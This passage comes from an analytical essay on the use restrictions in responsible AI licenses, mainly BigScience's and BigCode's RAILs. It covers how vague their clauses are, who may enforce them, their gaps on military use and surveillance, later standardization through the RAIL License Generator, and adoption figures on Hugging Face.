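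The registry example is weaker. Publishing the names of convicted offenders damages their reputations, which the definition of "Harm" includes, but the clause on personal data applies only to someone who publishes the data with the purpose of harming others. A registry normally exists to warn the public. Downing could answer that its operators know the damage is certain, and the law sometimes treats such knowledge as intention, but "purpose" usually requires more than knowledge. Her example would have been a good one against BLOOM's broader clause. It works against version 1 only in unusual cases, such as when a vigilante lists offenders so that their neighbors will drive them out.

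Two clauses might apply to an underwear advertisement. Clause (l) forbids uses intended to discriminate *against* people. A shop that uses the model to send an advertisement for bras only to women discriminates in the loose sense, because it sorts people by sex, a legally protected characteristic, but it is hard to see how it means to put men at a disadvantage. Clause (k) applies to an advertisement that makes readers unhappy with their bodies only if the shop intentionally exploits a group's vulnerabilities to distort its members' behavior in a way likely to cause harm. An ordinary advertisement would probably be allowed, though one aimed at anxious teenagers might not.

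Downing argues more generally that clause (l) must cover some lawful discrimination, and the license does not specify which. Clause (a) already bans everything illegal, so clause (l) would add nothing if it covered only illegal discrimination. That inference is sound as far as it goes, because courts prefer not to read a clause as having no effect. BigCode offers a modest version of the same idea in its FAQ, explaining that some countries have no laws protecting people against some of the listed uses and that the contract applies the same restrictions everywhere. A landlord in a country without fair-housing laws would therefore breach the license by using StarCoder to screen out tenants of one religion.

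Under this explanation, clause (l) has an effect without making every distinction a breach. But it leaves unclear whether a theater may offer cheap tickets to people over sixty-five, which is lawful in many places but deliberately disadvantages younger people. A definition of "discriminate" that excluded distinctions with a fair justification would have settled the question.

BigCode wrote its FAQ for the May release, two months before Downing's article, so it was not a reply to her. BigCode does concede in the FAQ that drafting restrictions everyone agrees on and understands "is a challenge", because some will be too generic and others too narrow to cover harmful uses. The FAQ gives examples for only six of the fourteen clauses, and none for the clauses on discrimination or disparagement.

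### Who may enforce the list

The lawyer Kyle Mitchell raised a different kind of vagueness in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a January 2023 post about BigScience's general license. He asked who could act on a breach, rather than what the list forbids. The license requires anyone who shares the model to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision". Mitchell points out that this obliges them to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it leaves open who may do so.

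Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the company's version to harass him online. He cannot tell from the license whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, whether the company must act, or whether BigScience could sue the company if it doesn't. Under a later sentence in the license, the company must "require" its users to comply. He could argue that this means putting the rule in a contract, threatening violators or taking them to court.

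The preamble of BigScience's license, which ScanCode LicenseDB also reproduces, gives part of an answer. It says BigScience added the restrictions so that "the licensor" could enforce the license in cases of misuse. That covers BigScience and the people who got the model from it, but it does not help much in Mitchell's example, where the company has its own contract with the harasser and is a licensor too.

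The RAIL Initiative describes a gentler process in its FAQ, which it wrote before BigCode finished the interim license and therefore before Mitchell's post. A licensor who finds a breach should first talk to the user, then perhaps ask the platform that hosts the model to take it down, and go to court only in exceptional cases. Outsiders may report misuse to the licensor or the platform, but the FAQ does not give them, or the victims of misuse, a right to sue.

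Mitchell thought a stronger license could require downstream developers to enforce the restrictions and report suspected violations to the original developers, and could let the people harmed enforce the restrictions themselves. He suspected that the actual license expressed ethical concern more than a determination to stop abuse. Version 1 omits both sentences he criticized. BigCode made compliance a condition of the license and described the document as an agreement between the user and the licensor, which makes the licensor's position clearer. But BigCode adopted none of his stronger proposals, and a victim of harassment still has no stated right to sue.

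### Restrictions that are only similar

BigCode also loosened the requirement to pass on the restrictions. Under the interim license, a company that shared the model or a derivative had to pass on at least the same restrictions. Version 1 also accepts "a similar set of restrictions" that accomplishes the same purpose. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) mentions this option too. BigCode's FAQ gives the example of a company that builds a coding assistant and already has comparable terms in its contracts. The company can keep its own wording or put the restrictions in its product documentation, as long as the contract requires customers to follow the documentation.

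This is convenient and could make the rules clearer, because a company may replace a vague clause with a precise one. But Attachment A does not state the purpose of each restriction, so somebody has to guess the purpose before deciding whether a substitute achieves it. Suppose the company replaces the medical clause with a rule that a nurse must approve all medical advice. The substitute is similar enough if the purpose was to keep a trained person involved, but it may not be if the purpose was to make sure that patients still see a doctor.

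The uncertainty grows each time the model is passed on. A customer who builds on the coding assistant may write a third list of restrictions, similar to the second, and after a few rounds the wording could differ noticeably from BigCode's. Two rules in version 1 limit this. No one may share the model on terms that contradict Attachment A, and everyone who shares it must give recipients a copy of the original license. But the second rule also leaves a customer with two lists, and version 1 does not specify which one decides a dispute if the customer has followed the company's wording but broken BigCode's. Later efforts tried to standardize the clauses instead.

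### Vagueness in court and outside it

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued to enforce responsible-use terms. They found this significant because good test cases existed. Many people had used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which its license would forbid. It was the San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, who sued over such images, and the defendants were websites that misused open models. As of December 2026, no court ruling on the use restrictions in a RAIL is known.

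A copyright license gives permission that the user would otherwise lack, so a user who breaks its conditions can be sued for infringement. Henderson and Lemley argue that a model's parameters probably have no copyright, because they are functional and an automated process produces them. If so, the user never needed permission. The licensor can still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law overrides contract claims that amount to a private copyright, and US appeals courts disagree about which claims do.

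Use restrictions have a better chance here than bans on building competing models, since they concern what people do with a model rather than whether they copy it. Henderson and Lemley expect vague terms to face more scrutiny and think that highly specific terms far removed from copying may survive. By that standard, BigCode's ban on fully automated asylum decisions looks fairly strong and its ban on disparaging others looks weak. The move to intent wording may help less than expected. Henderson and Lemley quote a court's view that adding an element such as intent changes the scope of a claim but not its nature. However, they also think a rule about the purpose of publishing something might be different enough from copyright to stand.

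Even a clear list of prohibited uses would bind only people who had agreed to it. BigCode requires users to accept the license before they download StarCoder, so it has an agreement with them. But someone who gets a copy from another person with the terms removed has not agreed to them, and without a copyright BigCode could do little about it.

So vagueness probably most affects people who never go to court. Henderson and Lemley note that companies may obey doubtful terms to avoid a lawsuit, and warn that such terms can discourage honest research without stopping people who act in bad faith. For example, a newspaper that reads clause (g) carefully may bar its reporters from using the model, even though the clause was meant for harassers, who are unlikely to have read it.

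## 2023 to 2026: missing prohibitions, added clauses and attempts at a standard list

Neither the thirteen clauses for BLOOM nor the fourteen for StarCoder mention weapons, military use or biometric surveillance (identifying people by their faces, voices or other bodily traits). No clause specifically prohibits an arms maker from using StarCoder to write missile guidance code, or a shopping center from using it to write a program that recognizes customers' faces. The 2019 licenses had at least forbidden inferring a person's identity.

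The EU's draft AI Act, from which BigScience took two clauses, may partly explain the gap. The draft exempted systems made only for military purposes, so there was no military rule for BigScience to copy. It also limited live biometric identification by police in public places, but BigScience left that rule out, which is understandable for a model that handles only text.

### Whether other clauses fill the gap

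Both lists forbid breaking the law, but most of what an army does is lawful in its own country. BigScience's clause also covers international law, so using the model to plan an attack on civilians would breach it. The licensor would have to prove a war crime to enforce the clause in that case. Whether the clause prohibits surveillance depends on the country, and it does not stop police from scanning faces in a crowd where that is lawful.

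A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense concerned the same gap. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use*, they could not agree on mass surveillance of US citizens or on lethal weapons that operate without human control. The article warns that letting governments use AI for anything lawful risks widespread violations of human rights law and the laws of war. A RAIL that prohibits only illegal uses sets nearly the same standard.

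BLOOM's clause (i), which prohibits harming people because of their social behavior, accidentally fills part of the gap. It covers an army that uses the model to pick people to kill based on their intercepted messages, because the army is harming them for their behavior. BigCode's version requires an intention to harm, which the army has. Neither version covers software that aims a missile at a tank.

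### Military and surveillance clauses

Edge Impulse, whose software puts machine learning on sensors and other small devices, had banned military use by June 2022. Its *Responsible AI License* (2022) forbids use for "any military purpose", any use by a military organization, and any project that such an organization pays for. Restrictions based on who uses or pays for the product are easy to apply, but they cover a lot of harmless work. The license's definition of "Military" includes the Department of Homeland Security, so that department's disaster agency would need written permission to use the product for flood warnings. The definition excludes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so a university may develop a prosthetic hand with a DARPA grant but not with an Army grant.

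The Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research group, based its ban on the purpose of the use instead. AI2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* (2024), which covers the models and datasets it considers least risky, forbids use for "military weapons purposes", nuclear weapons technology and military surveillance. An army may use an AI2 model for its payroll, which Edge Impulse would not allow. But the surveillance ban includes "any research or development", so a university would breach the license by testing how well a model spots troop movements, even to warn about the danger.

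AI2 also forbids "real time" remote biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement, a practice that BigScience had left out. The clause does not cover police who run face recognition on the previous day's camera footage, because that is not real time. It also does not cover the shopping center if the center recognizes customers only to sell them things.

AI2 fixed the BLOOM clause on justice and asylum by adding the word "predictive". AI2's version forbids only the "predictive administration" of these processes, so a legal aid charity may translate a refugee's testimony, but a police force may not score people's likelihood of offending. However, AI2's list has only six restrictions, and none covers discrimination, defamation, medical advice or harm to minors.

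A later, undated version of Edge Impulse's *Responsible AI License* lists nineteen prohibited uses. It keeps the military ban, repeats most of BLOOM's clauses and adds practices that the final AI Act prohibits, such as scraping images to build face databases and recognizing emotions at work or in education. It omits the Act's exception for emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Several of the new bans, such as "Social scoring", name a practice without defining it.

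Edge Impulse also treats some doubtful uses as prohibited. It advises against high-risk uses, such as employment and law enforcement, without banning them all, but it prohibits any high-risk use that is "arguably a Prohibited Use". An employer that ranks job applicants with the product could therefore be in breach even if it has the stronger case that its ranking does not discriminate.

### What the licenses have in common

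McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues sorted 77 clauses from seven licenses into 22 types in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). The licenses included BigScience's and BigCode's, AI2's ImpACT family, Meta's Llama 2 terms, the license for the robotics platform GRID, and AI Pubs RAIL. The RAIL Initiative published AI Pubs RAIL in March 2023 as a set of licenses for researchers releasing code or models with their papers. AAAI, a scientific society for AI, offered the set to its authors a month later (*RAIL License*, 2023). The set's drafters reasoned in the RAIL Initiative's *AI Pubs RAIL Licenses* that some restrictions can be looser when only researchers may use the code or models.

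The conference version of the study, *Position* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024), added Databricks' model DBRX, bringing the comparison to eight.

| Licenses with the prohibition | Type of prohibition |
|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | defaming, disparaging or harassing; harming minors; undisclosed machine-made content; breaking the law |
| 6 of 8 | discrimination; false information; fully automated decisions; harmful use of personal data; promoting harassment or bullying |
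| 5 of 8 | justice, policing, immigration and asylum; altering a person's likeness without consent |
| 4 of 8 | medical advice; exploiting vulnerabilities |
| 2 of 8 | building military weapons; military surveillance; live biometric identification for law enforcement; malware |
| 1 of 8 | deploying weapons; inferring personal information; risk of death or injury (two types); not disclosing known dangers |

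Only GRID's license banned deploying weapons. It shared the biometric ban with AI2's licenses, while Llama 2 shared AI2's bans on military surveillance and on building military weapons. Only Llama 2 had the other four prohibitions in the last row. Its restrictions are in Meta's acceptable use policy, which covers self-harm, violence and controlled drugs. BigScience and BigCode name none of these.

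AI2's license text confirms its entries for weapons, military surveillance and biometric identification. BigScience's clauses, however, differ in important ways from the categories McDuff and colleagues use. Their medical category is a ban with exceptions for accredited systems, overseen research and professional oversight, but BigScience's clause has none of these exceptions. Their false-information category includes lies told "for economic gain", so it covers someone who publishes invented miracle cures, while BigScience's clause does not.

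The researchers also held half-hour interviews with four people who had released AI projects under such licenses. One, a roboticist, needed terms about destroying people or property, which existing licenses lacked. Another said that licensing was "not our expertise". The participants liked the idea of making an agreement by ticking boxes. Because all four had already chosen these licenses, they can explain why adopters wanted a template, but their answers are poor evidence of what keeps other developers away.

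### Ten mandatory clauses

The RAIL Initiative launched its License Generator in March 2024. According to the initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator*, the developer picks a license type, marks whether it covers an application, a model or source code, and adds restrictions. The tool then produces the full license text with an identification number so that others can trace the version.

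*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) lists all 25 clauses. Ten appear in every license.

| Mandatory clause forbids | Difference from earlier lists |
|---|---|
| discriminating against or exploiting people because of protected characteristics or vulnerabilities | does not specify whether unintentional discrimination counts |
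| use for justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum | about as broad as BLOOM's clause |
| false or misleading information for economic gain or to deceive the public | no purpose of harming others required |
| synthesizing or altering a person's appearance or voice without informed consent | covers parody and jokes |
| autonomous conversation without prior disclosure and consent | disclosure alone is not enough |
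| fully automated decisions that create, change or end an obligation | no exception for disclosure |
| fully automated decisions that damage legal rights, without disclosure and an appeal | adds the right to appeal |
| inferring more personal information from personal information without informed consent | narrower than the 2019 surveillance clauses |
| medical advice or clinical decisions without necessary accreditation | exceptions for overseen research and professional oversight |
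| weaponry or warfare | not in BLOOM's or StarCoder's list |

Several of these clauses fix earlier problems. The publisher of miracle cures is now in breach, as is anyone who fakes a photograph of a candidate taking a bribe, even as a joke. The clinic's form reader, which the 2019 license forbade, is probably allowed because it copies a name without inferring anything. But matching a stranger's face to a name is inferring personal information, so this clause covers much biometric surveillance without mentioning it. A hospital may use a model under a doctor's supervision if the system has any certification the law requires. An accredited system may even work without a doctor, which BigCode's wording prohibited if the system replaced professional care.

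Other clauses repeat earlier problems. The legal aid charity is in breach again. The clause it breaches is mandatory, so a developer who builds a translation model for asylum hearings cannot use the generator. The shop whose chatbot grants refunds is also in breach again, even if it tells customers that a machine decides. A comedian who has a model imitate a politician's voice now needs the politician's consent.

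The rule on autonomous conversation is hard to follow by telephone. A dentist's automated reminder service must get the patient's consent before the conversation starts, so the practice would have to ask when the patient books, not at the beginning of the call. The weapons clause reads only "For weaponry or warfare" and defines neither term. It plainly covers missile guidance, but whether it covers a program that helps army surgeons schedule operations near the front is open to argument.

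The ten mandatory clauses differ from the most common prohibitions in the 2024 comparison. The weapons clause became mandatory although few of the eight licenses had anything like it. The ban on lawbreaking, which seven of them had, became optional. The ban on harming minors, also in seven, is not among the 25 clauses. The discrimination clause covers exploiting a child because of her age, but this is much narrower than a ban on harming minors "in any way".

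### Fifteen optional clauses and how often people chose them

McDuff and colleagues examined 308 licenses that people had made with the generator by 16 May 2025, after removing those with no name or with "test" in the name. More than half covered a model and nearly half covered source code. The most popular type allowed only research use.

| Optional clause forbids | Share of the 308 licenses |
|---|---|
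| deceiving or misleading others, including not disclosing known dangers of the system | 25% |
| defaming, disparaging, harassing or exploiting others | 24% |
| breaking any law | 23% |
| promoting harassment, threats or bullying | 21% |
| spreading personal data that can harm someone or invade privacy | 20% |
| malware | 19% |
| discrimination or unlawful conduct in jobs, credit, housing or other essentials | 18% |
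| unlabeled machine-made content in public | 18% |
| damaging a person's reputation | 18% |
| building military weapons or aiding nuclear proliferation | 17% |
| academic dishonesty | 17% |
| military surveillance | 16% |
| activities that risk death or injury, including self-harm and controlled substances | 14% |
| medical advice without external human validation | 14% |
| activities that risk death or injury, including inciting violence | 13% |

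About half of the users customized their clauses. If customizing means adding at least one optional clause, about half of the customized licenses include the deception clause and about a quarter include the clause on inciting violence. The researchers name malware among the most popular subjects, but it ranks sixth in their table.

They suggest that users can picture a text generator producing fake news more easily than one causing bodily harm. They do not think users consider death or injury less serious. This is plausible, but they did not ask users for their reasons, and the mandatory clauses might also explain some of the numbers. A developer whose license already bans "weaponry or warfare" has little reason to add a clause about building weapons, and the mandatory medical clause makes the optional one less necessary.

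The sample also includes only people who found the tool and chose to use it, so it cannot show what AI developers in general want to forbid. Some of the generated licenses may never have been used. The figures count each license equally, whether it covers a student project or a widely used model.

ccBT (2025), a BitTorrent file-sharing project, shows how far the choices can drift from the product. Its license, generated in October 2025, includes the ten mandatory clauses and fourteen of the fifteen optional ones, omitting only the one on inciting violence. Users may not employ the program "in furtherance of" unaccredited medical advice, for instance. A court clerk who uses it to send case files to a judge arguably breaches the clause on the administration of justice. The RAIL Initiative had warned that overly restrictive licenses might discourage adoption, but the generator lets a user tick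 every box.

McDuff and colleagues call their approach "standardized customization". It standardizes the wording of each clause but not which clauses a license includes, and fifteen optional clauses allow 32,768 combinations. A developer who combines artifacts under two such licenses must generally comply with the restrictions of both, though the common wording makes the two lists easy to compare.

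### More licenses but a smaller share

McDuff and colleagues found that in January 2024, RAILs covered 41,700 of the 174,163 licensed model repositories on Hugging Face, or 24%, up from 1% in September 2022. But RAILs ranked fourth among license types by downloads. Image generators were the most common kind of model under a RAIL, which the researchers attribute to Stable Diffusion. Many of these repositories therefore probably use a RAIL more because they must pass on the original model's restrictions than because their developers made a new decision about what to forbid.

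In the 2025 study, 12.1% of the almost 650,000 licensed repositories used RAILs. That share had halved, but the number of repositories under RAILs had risen to roughly 78,000. Open-source licenses without use restrictions covered 61.5%.

Some developers dropped their use restrictions. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had forbidden military use in the license for its early models, and its V3 model still came with use restrictions. But in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under the MIT license, which has none. Another company building on V3 would have had to pass on its restrictions, but that duty binds those who receive a model, not its owner. McDuff and colleagues report that AI2 likewise moved its Dolma training dataset from an ImpACT license to one without use restrictions. They think such changes reflect uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardized or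 tested in court.

They hope that IEEE 2840, a standard for responsible AI licensing, will make the lists more consistent. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, had recently published the standard when they wrote. In September 2026 the RAIL Initiative was still inviting suggestions for future versions of its licenses on its home page, but announced no new text there.

Developers still use the older lists. Supertone, a company that makes speech models, uses BigScience's license of August 2022 with all thirteen restrictions unchanged. The ban on impersonating people without their consent suits a voice model, but the medical clause fits poorly, because a pharmacy that has the model read a doctor's dosage instructions to a blind customer is arguably using it to provide medical advice. The list has no military clause, so an army may use the model to announce targets to a gun crew.
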